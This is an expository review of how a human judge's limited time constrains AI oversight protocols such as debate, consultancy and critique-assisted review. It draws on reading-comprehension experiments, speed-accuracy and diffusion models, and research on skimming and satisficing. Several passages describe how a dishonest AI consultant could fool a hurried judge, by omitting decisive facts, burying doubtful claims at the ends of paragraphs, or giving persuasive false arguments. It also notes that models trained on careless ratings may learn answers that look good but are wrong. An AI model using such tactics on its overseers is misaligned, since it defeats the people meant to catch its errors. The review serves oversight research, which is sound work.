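# How an overseer's time budget limits debate, consultancy and critique-assisted oversight

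## What does an overseer's time budget consist of?

AI oversight means checking an AI system's outputs, either to correct the system during training or to catch a bad output before anyone relies on it. People do much of this checking. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers that earn high ratings. RLHF is practical because judging an answer is typically faster and easier than producing one, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*.

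That advantage shrinks as the system comes to know more than the person rating it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks of rising difficulty. On the easiest, a person can show the system what to do. On harder ones, a person cannot do the task but can recognise success, as when a simulated robot performs a backflip. On still harder ones, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) warns that if evaluators do not check carefully, a model trained on their ratings may learn to give answers that look good but are systematically wrong. Researchers call the problem of supervising systems that know more than their raters *scalable oversight*.

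*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives two separate reasons why a person may be unable to supervise an AI agent. The agent may work outside the person's field, or it may work faster than the person can review. This lack of time is already a problem in software. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that the volume of AI-written code quickly exceeds what people can oversee thoroughly.

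### Debate, consultancy and critique-assisted review

The *judge*, or overseer, is the person or model that decides whether an AI system's answer is right. An *oversight protocol* is a fixed procedure by which the judge receives information and reaches a verdict.

In *debate*, two experts argue for opposing answers. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday, where one agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The agents follow a single line of objection and reply instead of listing everything that matters about Alaska and Bali, and the judge treats the outcome as evidence about the arguments neither agent made. This could save the judge time,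 but it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical matter in each setting.

*Consultancy* has one expert and no opponent. The expert, who may be arguing for the wrong answer, tries to persuade a judge who asks questions. In an example from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the true statement is that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight, and the other is that the policy concerned exploratory research. The consultant defends whichever statement the experimenters assign. The judge reads that case and the consultant's replies to questions, then chooses a statement. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed the protocol as a worst-case version of RLHF and set the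 chance of a dishonest consultant at one half. If the consultant leaves out the decisive fact, the judge can learn it only by asking questions.

In *critique-assisted review*, the judge reads the source, an answer and a list of the answer's alleged flaws, decides whether each flaw is real, and then decides whether the answer is acceptable. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a story about a king, whose setting a model summarised as a medieval kingdom. The critique objected that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. A reader can confirm this from the story's last words, which name the king as Steve from Minecraft. The protocol is in everyday use. In a talk titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reported that an OpenAI model reviews every code change the company's engineers propose.

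### The forms a budget takes

A *judge budget* is whatever the judge may spend on one verdict. Experimenters and theorists have measured it in different units, and a result in one unit does not automatically convert to another.

The simplest budget is a fixed time limit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) let judges read a question for as long as they liked. The judges then had 90 seconds with a long story, two opposing arguments and the quotations supporting them, and another 30 seconds to choose an answer. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) allowed five minutes per question about a story, after which the software submitted whichever answer the participant had selected. A time limit sets only a maximum, and most of Parrish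 and colleagues' judges answered before theirs ran out.

Another approach is to let the judge continue at a price. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the formula

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. A judge who has reached a well-founded 95% can expect about −0.29 before the charge for rounds, so even complete certainty would add only 0.29, which is the price of fewer than six more rounds. The rule therefore pushes the judge to stop once another round is unlikely to teach much. The price was in points on a leaderboard, since the judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored, and it fell on rounds and not on minutes.

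Text limits restrict how much the judge is given to read, but not how long the judge may think about it. In the same experiment, each debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be verbatim quotation, so one round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. A lone consultant got double both allowances, which kept the text per round equal across the two protocols. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words to keep human judges attentive.

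Theorists tend to count checks. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's work as the number of bits, or yes-or-no symbols, that the judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly, which may be far fewer than the transcript contains. One debater can write out a whole calculation, the other can point to one step as mistaken, and the judge then checks only that step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also models human judgement as a resource that a good protocol uses only a few times. Counting checks gives a clean measure, but it treats a check that takes a second the same as one that takes an afternoon.

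Outside the laboratory, a reviewer usually has a queue, so time spent on one item leaves less for the rest. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes a supervisor who cannot review every decision made by a fleet of continuously running agents, and who must choose which agents to examine and when an agent has to pause and ask. Irving and colleagues expected the same shortage of reviewing time in training, and proposed using a model that predicts human verdicts to judge most debates in the person's place.

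Regulation mostly assumes that overseers have the capacity to review. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be overseen by people who can detect and address anomalies. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal when the volume of material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. It cites an analysis of more than two million preprints in which researchers who took up language models raised their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background. The argument applies only if review capacity grows slowly, submitters can easily add material, and reviewers or their employers take the blame for missed errors.

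### The QuALITY dataset

Several of the experiments on judges use questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset. It contains 6,737 four-option questions about 381 texts, most of them science fiction stories and the rest magazine articles and other non-fiction. A typical text is about 5,000 words long, which Bowman and colleagues estimate would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

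Pang and colleagues tested every question on two kinds of reader. Timed readers first saw the question and its four options with no time limit. They then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to choose. Untimed readers read the whole text and answered all 20 questions about it, which took them roughly 50 to 60 minutes. Because one reading served for all 20 questions, an hour's work comes to three minutes per question, about four times the timed readers' 45 seconds.

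Pang and colleagues placed a question in a hard subset if most of its five timed readers got it wrong. The subset holds 3,360 questions, or half the collection. Timed readers score under 50% on it, while untimed readers reach 89%. This difference does not measure the value of unhurried reading, because the questions were selected for low timed accuracy. At most two of the five timed readers answered each question correctly, so their accuracy could not exceed 40% on any question in the subset.

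Chance alone would produce part of such a gap. Suppose every timed reader had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. Half the time, two or fewer of the five would succeed and the question would count as hard. Recorded accuracy on questions that entered the subset this way would average 31%, although a fresh group of timed readers would average 50%.

Using the full collection removes this filter, but the writers still earned a bonus for each clear question that untimed readers could answer and most timed readers could not. Timed readers answered 48.2% of all the writers' questions correctly, against 93.5% for untimed readers. These percentages measure slightly different things, since the 93.5% is the majority vote of three people and the 48.2% is an average of individuals. Timed readers also improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last.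 QuALITY shows that more time makes a very large difference on some questions, but it is a poor guide to how much time would help on questions not chosen for that property.

Later experiments use questions selected in this way, and some narrow the selection further. Michael and colleagues used only hard questions that all the untimed readers had answered correctly, and dropped those that could be answered from a sentence or two of the story. They and Parrish and colleagues also reduced the four options to two, the correct answer and a wrong one that had already proved tempting. A judge who scores 50% in these experiments has therefore done no better than guessing, which would have yielded 25% in Pang and colleagues' own tests.

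### Hidden text as a substitute for missing expertise

QuALITY became popular in this field because it makes an expert easy to simulate. Researchers want to know whether a judge can supervise a system that knows more than the judge does, but they need to know the right answer to score the verdict. Michael and colleagues met both needs by letting the debaters but not the judge read the story. The stories are fiction, so general knowledge is little help, and in 91% of debates the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%.

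The debaters have access to a text that this judge lacks, and reading can remove that kind of disadvantage. Michael and colleagues note that if a debate ran indefinitely, the debaters could reveal the entire story and a patient judge would know as much as they do, which was one reason for penalizing judges for each round. But a layperson who reads every word of an argument in advanced mathematics may still be unable to tell whether it is sound.

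A time limit can create a similarly fragile gap. Bowman and colleagues relied on the five-minute limit to keep participants from being able to answer the questions unaided, but one of their five readers scored 89% alone, while the other four averaged 49%. They excluded this person, apparently an exceptional speed-reader, from the results.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call the restriction to quoted passages artificial, since future systems will probably differ from people in reasoning and factual knowledge as well as in what they have read. They kept some hidden-text tasks and added others in mathematics, logic, science and image interpretation, where a weaker AI judge sees the same material as the stronger debaters. Carro and colleagues extended the idea to human judges, using laypeople to judge debates on ten little-known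 scientific and technological developments between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with no privileged text. This is closer to the situation that worries researchers, but the size of the gap between judge and debaters is harder to control. Carro and colleagues measured it by general benchmark rankings, which they acknowledge is a limited method.

### Evidence rate and accuracy ceiling

What extra time can do for a judge depends on whether the judge lacks a text or a skill. The *evidence rate* is how fast useful information reaches the judge. The *accuracy ceiling* is how often the judge would be right with unlimited time under the same protocol. Someone inspecting a used car might find the dents in five minutes and the rust in an hour. A mechanic pointing at the right places would raise the evidence rate by helping them find problems faster. But if the seller keeps the bonnet locked, the buyer could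 stay all week and still know little about the engine, so raising the accuracy ceiling would require unlocking it.

Debate has a similar limit. Irving and colleagues observe that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. A judge of that debate would be right half the time, however many rounds it ran.

Real errors are often harder to sort into those that more time would fix and those it would not. McAleese and colleagues paid experienced programmers to find bugs in AI-written code. The programmers took a median of about 50 minutes per example and caught fewer of the deliberately inserted bugs than AI critics did. McAleese and colleagues attributed most of the shortfall to three causes, in descending order of importance: the programmers wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked specialised knowledge, such as of a particular code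 library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. More time might have dealt with the first cause. It might also have helped with the second, because the programmers could consult reference manuals and might have learned some of an unfamiliar library in a few more hours. Without the manuals, studying the code for longer would not have taught them the library, and the gap in their knowledge would have been part of the ceiling.

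## How does accuracy rise with the time spent on a judgement?

Faster decisions tend to be less accurate, a pattern called the *speed-accuracy tradeoff*. Psychologists have studied the effect of speed on accuracy for more than a century, mostly with tasks far simpler than checking an AI system's work. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the first evidence to two separate studies in 1899, which showed that the accuracy of a movement varies with its speed. In 1911, Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer and found that accuracy varied in an orderly way with the time they took over each answer. Researchers have since found the tradeoff in monkeys, bumblebees and ant colonies, which choose a new nest less carefully after losing their old one.

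Henmon's participants answered at their own pace, so the results could not show how accurate they would have been if they had taken longer. Later experimenters controlled the timing by telling participants to favour speed or accuracy, rewarding fast answers, or setting deadlines. A stricter method uses a response signal, where participants may answer only when they get a cue, such as a tone, whose timing they cannot predict. Accuracy at each delay gives one point on a curve. People perform at chance at the shortest delays, then their accuracy rises quickly, then more slowly, and finally levels off.

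Someone interrupted halfway through a simple judgement has partial information and can use it to do better than chance. A rival theory held that people either guess or work the problem out properly, and that time pressure only changes how often they guess. The middle of the curve would then be just a mix of guesses and worked-out answers. Swensson tested this theory by asking people which of two tilted rectangles was longer and setting aside the answers that looked like guesses. On hard comparisons, accuracy in the remaining answers still varied with time. Reed got a similar result using response signals, which prevent people from guessing early.

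### The curve and its three parameters

*Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* (2020), a study of how people read sentences, uses the standard formula for the curve:

*d′*(*t*) = *L*(1 − exp(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀))) when *t* is greater than *t*₀, and 0 before that

*d′* (pronounced "d-prime") measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers convert the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong ones to positions on the standard bell curve, then subtract the second from the first. A judge who accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones has a *d′* of about 2. A judge who accepts 84% of both can't tell them apart and has a *d′* of zero.

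The parameter *t*₀ is the time at which the judge first has useful information. In a debate, the judge might spend that long reading the question and working out what the two sides disagree about. *b* is how quickly performance then approaches its limit, and it corresponds to the evidence rate. *L* is that limit, the accuracy ceiling in units of *d′*. The judge reaches about 63% of *L* at time *t*₀ + 1/*b*. If *t*₀ is one minute and *b* is 0.5 per minute, the judge reaches that level at three minutes, and every further two minutes closes about 63% of the remaining gap to *L*.

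An experiment by Heitz and Engle shows why it helps to measure *b* and *L* separately. Participants identified the middle letter in strings such as HHSHH, under deadlines of 200 to 700 milliseconds. People with high and low working memory capacity both began at chance and appeared to reach the same ceiling, but those with high capacity approached it faster. Testing at a single intermediate deadline would have shown that the high-capacity group was ahead, but not whether the others needed more time or would never catch up.

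The same problem arises in comparing oversight protocols, because their curves can cross. Suppose two protocols both have a *t*₀ of one minute, but one has a fast rate and a low ceiling (*b* = 1, *L* = 1.5) and the other has a slow rate and a high ceiling (*b* = 0.2, *L* = 2.5). For an unbiased judge who sees right and wrong answers equally often, the fast protocol gives 74% accuracy after three minutes and the slow one gives 66%. After 21 minutes, the fast protocol gives 77% and the slow one 89%. An experiment with a three-minute limit would therefore favour the fast protocol, even though the slow one is more accurate for a judge who has 21 minutes.

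### The diffusion model

The curve describes how accuracy grows but doesn't explain why. The leading explanation is based on a statistical procedure that Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. For example, an inspector might need to decide whether a batch of goods has too many defects to accept. Under Wald's procedure, the inspector tests items one at a time, keeps a running total of how strongly the results favour one conclusion over the other, and stops once the total favours either one strongly enough. Stone applied the idea to human choices in 1960.

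The *diffusion model* is a continuous version of this procedure. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) compares it to a tug-of-war. The judge starts with a tally of zero, favouring neither answer. Evidence moves the tally towards the right answer at an average rate *v*, called the drift, while random noise of strength *s* pushes it in both directions. The judge stops when the tally reaches a bound, either +*a* for the right answer or −*a* for the wrong one. A hurried judge sets *a* lower than a cautious one does.

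Waiting improves accuracy because the drift adds up faster than the noise. After *t* minutes the average tally, ignoring the bounds, is *vt*, while the typical size of the noise is *s*√*t*. With *v* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, the average tally after one minute is 0.5 and the noise is 1, so a verdict then could easily be wrong. After 16 minutes the average tally is 8 and the noise is 4.

Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give formulas for the error rate and the average decision time. In terms of *v*, *s* and *a*, they become:

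accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−2*av*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*/*s*²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows.

If both answers were equally likely at the start, a tally of *x* in favour of an answer makes the odds exp(2*vx*/*s*²) to 1 that the answer is right, however long the tally took to reach *x*. A judge who stops at *a* is therefore right at odds of exp(2*av*/*s*²) to 1, which gives the accuracy formula. The time formula divides the tally's average final value by *v*, because the tally moves by *v* per minute on average.

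For a judge with *s* = 1, *v* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, with time measured in minutes, the odds of a correct verdict are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, which is 88% accuracy. The tally ends at +2 in 88% of cases and at −2 in the other 12%, so its average final value is about 1.52. Dividing that by *v* gives a mean time of about three minutes.

Halving the drift to 0.25, as if the arguments had become half as informative, while keeping the same bound lowers accuracy to 73% and raises the mean time to about 3.7 minutes. The judge works about a fifth longer and makes more than twice as many mistakes. If the drift falls to zero, the judge spends four minutes on average and is right half the time. At a drift of 0.25, returning to 88% accuracy would require a higher bound and much more time.

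In this simple form of the model, a judge can reach any accuracy below 100% by raising the bound, as long as *v* is positive. Accuracy has a lower ceiling if the drift varies between cases and is sometimes zero or negative. Suppose the drift is 0.5 in nine cases out of ten and −0.5 in the tenth, where the evidence misleads the judge. With the bound at 2, overall accuracy is 80%. Raising the bound moves accuracy towards 90% but never above it, because the judge becomes more reliably wrong on the misleading cases. A persuasive false argument could cause negative drift in a judge who cannot tell that it is false.

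### Imposed limits and chosen times

Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, distinguish between free response, where the judge answers when satisfied, and interrogation, where the judge must answer at a set time. For a given error rate, Wald's sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average than any alternative, including taking a fixed number for every case.

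In the three-minute example, a judge who chose when to stop was right 88% of the time. If the same judge had to spend that average time on every case, accuracy would fall to 81%, and reaching 88% would take about 5.6 minutes per case. Choosing when to stop lets the judge save time on cases where the evidence quickly favours one side and spend it on close ones, which a fixed time per case prevents. The comparison assumes that the judge sets a sensible bound and sticks to it, which people under pressure may not do.

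Letting judges choose their own time also makes the results harder to interpret. A hard question can make an answer both slow and wrong, so comparing one person's fast and slow answers does not show the effect of time. If an experimenter assigns time limits at random, differences in accuracy between the groups show the effect of the limits. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, call response time *endogenous* when the decision-maker chooses it and *exogenous* when the experimenter constrains it.

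The diffusion model shows how this happens. When every case has the same drift and the judge starts out neutral, right and wrong verdicts take equally long on average. Suppose instead that half the cases are easy, with a drift of 1, and half are hard, with a drift of 0.25, while *s* stays at 1 and the bound at 2. The judge gets 98% of the easy cases right in about 1.9 minutes each, and 73% of the hard ones in about 3.7 minutes. Nearly all the mistakes come from the hard cases, so wrong verdicts average 3.6 minutes and right ones 2.7. Telling the judge to hurry would lower accuracy on both easy and hard cases, though a manager looking at these records might conclude that long deliberation causes mistakes.

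In 1978, Roger Ratcliff explained slow errors by differences in drift. A falling bound can also produce them, because a judge who demands less and less evidence as a deadline approaches will give the last answers on the weakest grounds. Van Maanen, van der Mijn and colleagues (2019) write in *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines* that this is the best policy for someone facing a deadline, although researchers disagree about whether people follow it. A person who guesses at once, by contrast, makes fast errors. Heitz reports that experiments have found both fast and slow errors, so the time a judge spent on a verdict is weak evidence of its quality unless one knows why the judge stopped.

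### Reasoning under a time limit

Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, found opposite patterns for the time people were allowed and the time they chose to take in a single experiment. Participants learned how three things, such as interest rates, trade deficits and retirement savings, affected one another. They then estimated the probability that one of them was in an unusual state, given what they knew about the other two. Each person answered the same questions under deadlines of 6, 9 and 20 seconds.

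The average error was 14.5 percentage points when people had 6 seconds to answer, 13.8 when they had 9 and 12.6 when they had 20. The difference between 6 and 9 seconds could be due to chance, but people did better with 20 seconds than with either shorter deadline. Within each deadline, however, slower answers were less accurate. Answers that were one standard deviation slower had about 16% more error under the 6-second limit and about 3% more under the 20-second limit. Someone who compared answers only within one deadline would wrongly conclude that extra time reduces accuracy.

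More than tripling the shortest deadline, to 20 seconds, reduced the average error by less than two points. This was a modest gain, given that answering "50%" to every question would have produced an average error of 18 points. Kolvoort and colleagues had excluded 15 of their 41 participants for average errors above 18 points, so the results describe people who had understood the task.

Participants made two kinds of mistake as much with 20 seconds to answer as with 6. First, they misjudged competing explanations. Suppose a friend has a headache that only flu or drinking could have caused. Learning that the friend drank last night should make flu seem less likely. In equivalent questions, participants should have lowered their estimates by 11.4 points, but on average they raised them by 4.9. Second, they let a fact influence their estimates after another fact had made the first one irrelevant.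 These errors look like part of a ceiling on accuracy, but 20 seconds is still short, and a person with half an hour and a pencil might work out the correct probabilities.

*Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (Gonthier, 2023) gave people more time and harder puzzles. It used Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which each puzzle is a grid of figures with one missing, which the test-taker picks from eight options. Gonthier randomly assigned 295 students to solve 18 puzzles in 10 minutes, in 20 minutes or with no time limit. The clock ran only while a puzzle was on the screen.

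| Time limit | Average time used | Average correct out of 18 | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 minutes | 10.47 | 63% |
| 20 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 9.22 | 56% |
| 10 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 8.52 | 52% |

Students given 20 minutes got 1.25 fewer puzzles right on average than students with no limit, even though nearly all the students with no limit finished within about 20 minutes. Those given 20 minutes hurried from the start, spending an average of 21 seconds on the first puzzle compared with 30 seconds for students with no limit, and they left about half their time unused. Running out of time explains almost none of the loss, since the 99 students in the 20-minute group left only four puzzles unreached between them. A 10-minute limit lowered the average score further, but the additional drop was small enough that it could be due to chance.

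Gonthier suggests that the students could not tell how hard the later puzzles would be and saved time in case they needed it. The countdown on the screen may also have made them anxious. If so, telling people that most test-takers finish comfortably might help, although the experiment did not test this. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann cite several studies in which people changed their behaviour because they wrongly believed they were short of time. In van Maanen and colleagues' experiment, sitting in water at 38°C made people overestimate how much time had passed. Fitting a model to their choices indicated that they also decided on less evidence.

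Gonthier also found that students under a time limit were less accurate than students without one who had spent the same time on a puzzle. Gonthier infers that pressure changes how people think as well as how long they think, perhaps because they check less or consider less of the information. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann describe a similar pattern in other decisions, where people under pressure gather less information and look at it more selectively. But comparing answers that took the same time brings back the problem that students choose how long to spend. A student who spends 40 seconds on a puzzle despite a countdown may be finding it harder than a student who spends 40 seconds with no clock. The difference in scores between the randomly assigned groups is stronger evidence, and it shows that time limits lower scores, whatever the mechanism.

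Stronger students also tended to be slower. The correlation between a student's score and average time per puzzle was 0.51 without a limit and 0.24 with the 10-minute limit. The best performers normally spent extra time on the hardest puzzles, and the limit largely stopped them from doing so. Their scores did not fall significantly more than other students' did. An employer who treated slow reviewing as a sign of low ability would probably penalise some of the best reviewers.

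### From seconds to minutes

Most of the evidence for the curve and the diffusion model comes from decisions much faster than an overseer's. *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* (2023) describes the diffusion model as typically applied to very fast choices, and gives a task lasting several seconds per trial as an exception. But some slower tasks fit the general idea. In 1958 Becker asked people to turn over lettered cards until they could tell which of two or more mixtures of letters the cards came from. Their behaviour roughly matched Wald's predictions, even though they weighed the evidence deliberately.

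Reading an argument differs from drawing cards in three ways that affect the mathematics. Each new card is an independent piece of evidence, but a debater's third paragraph may repeat the first in different words, and a judge who counts it again will become more confident without learning anything. The drift is also unlikely to stay constant when a story has long irrelevant stretches and one revealing sentence. And cards are drawn at random, whereas a dishonest consultant chooses what to show the judge.

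When one sentence settles a question, a reader's accuracy may jump instead of climbing gradually. Suppose readers guess between two answers until they find the decisive sentence, which they do at a constant average rate of 0.2 per minute. After five minutes, 63% of them will have found it, and the group's accuracy will be 82%, because half of those still guessing will be right by chance. Plotted over time, the group's accuracy will rise and flatten in a smooth curve like the one from the laboratory, even though each reader's accuracy jumps from 50% to 100%. The theory that Swensson's and Reed's results undermined for simple perceptual choices could therefore be roughly true of some reading tasks, and a reader interrupted before finding the sentence might have no partial knowledge to use.

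The general findings of the laboratory work are more likely to apply to oversight than its exact numbers. Extra time should bring diminishing returns in most tasks where a judge gathers evidence, and the difference between imposed and chosen time applies to any decision. Gonthier's task comes closest to an overseer's situation because it required minutes of sustained reasoning, but the students had all the information in front of them and nobody was trying to mislead them.

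The values of *b* and *L* for a judge reading a debate have to come from experiments with debates. Heitz notes that describing the curve mathematically requires at least three deadlines, and that five to eight are common. Bowman and colleagues' five-minute limit gives only one point. Pang and colleagues' timed and untimed readers give two, which is too few, because a curve with a low ceiling and a curve that is still rising can pass through the same two points.

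## What do people miss when they skim or settle for good enough?

A 5,000-word story from QuALITY takes 21 minutes to read at about 240 words a minute. Parrish and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds, enough to read 360 words, or about 7% of the story, with no time left for the two arguments. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes, enough for about 24%, and Pang and colleagues gave their timed readers 45 seconds, enough for less than 4%.

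These figures assume a realistic reading speed. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction, which tends to use shorter words, at 260. Most adults read fiction at 200 to 320 words a minute, so the story would take them 16 to 25 minutes. Difficult material may take longer. In two tests Brysbaert describes, students looked for a word that did not fit. They read at 309 words a minute in the test with primary-school passages and at 212 in the one with college-level passages.

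Training is unlikely to remove the limit on reading speed. In *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, Rayner, Schotter and colleagues (2016) conclude that people probably cannot double or triple their reading speed and still understand a text as well. Reading an entire story within Bowman and colleagues' five-minute limit would require a speed of 1,000 words a minute, so the participant who scored 89% under that limit probably found the relevant passages without reading everything.

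### How skimmers choose what to read

Duggan and Payne (2009), in *Text Skimming*, explain skimming with an idea from research on how animals look for food. A bird eating berries from a bush gets fewer per minute as the bush empties, and eventually does better by flying to the next one. A skimmer may likewise read a paragraph until it stops providing enough new information, then jump to the start of the next. Someone with very little time would need a faster rate of new information to keep reading, and so would move on sooner.

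Duggan and Payne tracked the eyes of students who had a little over five minutes to skim a text of about 3,000 words, adapted from a *Scientific American* article. Reading all of it would have required about 600 words a minute. The students spent more time on the first half of each paragraph than on the second, and more on paragraphs near the top of the page. They also spent longer on early pages, but readers who were not skimming did the same, so this is weaker evidence for the theory.

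This method works best when writers put their main points first, as they often do when they want to inform people. A dishonest consultant could exploit it by opening each paragraph with something true and familiar and putting the doubtful claim at the end.

### What skimming loses

In their first experiment, Duggan and Payne had 32 students skim one text and read either the first or second half of another at their normal pace, with the same amount of time for each. The students then judged from memory whether 54 statements were consistent with the whole text. The statements covered important ideas, minor details and inferences a reader could draw from the text, and half of each kind were false.

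| Type of statement | True statements accepted after skimming | False statements accepted after skimming | True statements accepted after reading half | False statements accepted after reading half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important ideas | 83% | 28% | 67% | 29% |
| Minor details | 70% | 40% | 61% | 32% |
| Inferences | 77% | 31% | 68% | 27% |

Students correctly judged about 78% of statements about the important ideas after skimming, compared with 69% after reading half the text. On minor details they were right about 65% of the time either way, and the small difference on inferences could be due to chance.

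Skimming also made students more likely to answer "true", both to true details and to false ones. In an overseer, that would mean a higher *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers accepted as right. Duggan and Payne found the same tendency in one of their three later experiments, and they suggest that skimmers may not realise how incomplete their understanding is.

Skimmers' advantage on important ideas also did not appear in every comparison. In the second experiment, the comparison group saw either the first or the second half of every paragraph, and remembered about as much as the skimmers did. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reading a little of every part of a document rather than from skill at finding the best sentences. Duggan and Payne, in *Skim reading by satisficing* (2011), later reanalysed the eye movements and found that readers did direct their attention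 to the most important information, which improved their scores. In two further experiments, Duggan and Payne laid the text out like a website. Skimming had no advantage when readers could move only up and down a menu, but it did when they could also follow direct links between related pages.

All four experiments compared skimmers with people who had seen only half the text, so they do not show how much skimming loses compared with reading everything. Masson's 1982 experiments, which Duggan and Payne describe, come closer to showing this. Masson varied how fast people read texts of 400 to 1,000 words. Faster reading reduced accuracy by about the same amount for important statements, unimportant ones and inferences.

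Duggan and Payne are cautious about this result because a short text may contain little that a reader can safely skip, and because losses that begin at different levels are hard to compare. When Masson's readers read stories at normal speed, their *d′* was about 2.2 for important statements and 1.8 for unimportant ones. An equal fall from those two levels need not mean an equal loss of understanding.

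The experiments suggest that skimming is a sensible way to get the main ideas of a long document, but a poor way to check its details. That is a serious weakness in an overseer, because a single wrong number or missing condition can make an answer wrong. Unlike Duggan and Payne's students, who could not look back at the text during the test, a judge who still has the text can recheck a detail, but only after noticing that it needs checking.

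### Dividing time among several texts

A judge with several documents also has to decide how long to spend on each. Reader and Payne (2007), in *Allocating time across multiple texts*, gave people either 7 or 15 minutes to learn about the human heart from four texts of varying difficulty. Readers could glance at all four and pick the best, or start one and stay with it for as long as it seemed useful. Far more of them stayed with a text while it seemed useful. Readers who already knew more about the heart spent more of their time on the harder texts.

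Wilkinson, Reader and Payne (2012), in *Adaptive browsing*, repeated the exercise with four or eight texts, ranging from a children's book to a medical textbook. For 46 of the 60 students analysed, the first visit to each text was the longest, which suggests that they judged each text while reading it. Only four looked through several texts before settling down to read.

Under time pressure, these students spent a larger share of their time on easier material. With 15 minutes for four texts, they spent 40% of their time on the easiest text and 11% on the hardest. Students who had at least 30 minutes spent 26% and 17%. Focusing on easier texts is reasonable when every text is reliable and the reader wants to learn as much as possible. In a debate, it could lead a hurried judge to read more of whichever side is easier to follow, even if the other side is correct.

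### Settling for an acceptable answer

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term *satisficing* in 1956, combining "satisfy" and "suffice". He argued that people often lack the information or computing power to find the best option, so they decide what would be acceptable, examine options one at a time and take the first that qualifies. If nothing qualifies after a while, they may lower their standard. Someone selling a house, for example, might accept the first offer above a chosen price without waiting for others.

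For a judge reading arguments, the standard could be a level of confidence, like the bound in the diffusion model. Simon's account predicts that the order of the arguments will matter. A judge satisfied with 85% confidence might reach it after reading a persuasive case for the wrong answer, and stop before reading the reply that exposes the mistake. A protocol could prevent this by requiring the judge to read both sides before giving a verdict.

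Jon Krosnick, who researches survey methods, applied the idea of satisficing to people answering questionnaires. A careful respondent has to understand the question, search memory, combine what they recall and choose an answer. Krosnick distinguishes people who do all this less thoroughly from those who skip the search and give an answer that merely looks reasonable. Either kind may choose the first plausible option, agree with whatever the question asserts, or give every item in a list the same rating. Krosnick expects these shortcuts to be more common when the task is hard and when people have less ability or motivation.

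If judges behave the same way, a habit of agreeing would have different effects in each protocol:

- In consultancy, the judge would tend to accept the consultant's claims, which would raise the false positive rate whenever the consultant is defending a wrong answer.
- In critique-assisted review, the judge might agree that every alleged flaw is real and reject answers that are actually fine.
- In debate, the judge cannot agree with both sides, so the habit would not settle the verdict, though a judge making little effort might still favour whichever side came first.

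Researchers could test the last prediction by showing the same debate in both orders. If verdicts change with the order, judges are relying on position as well as content. Such shortcuts could also mislead anyone studying raters' judgements. *Satisficing*, a paper on the demands of survey questions, warns that they can dramatically distort the conclusions researchers draw from correlations. Two raters who both favour the first answer they read will agree more often than chance, even if neither has assessed its quality.

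### Stopping after one find and missing rare errors

People who search images for a living are prone to two failures that may also affect overseers. Radiologists call one *satisfaction of search*. After finding one abnormality on a scan, such as a fracture, they become more likely to miss a second, such as a tumour. The other is the *low-prevalence effect*, in which searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A baggage screener who almost never sees a weapon is more likely to overlook one than a screener who sees them often.

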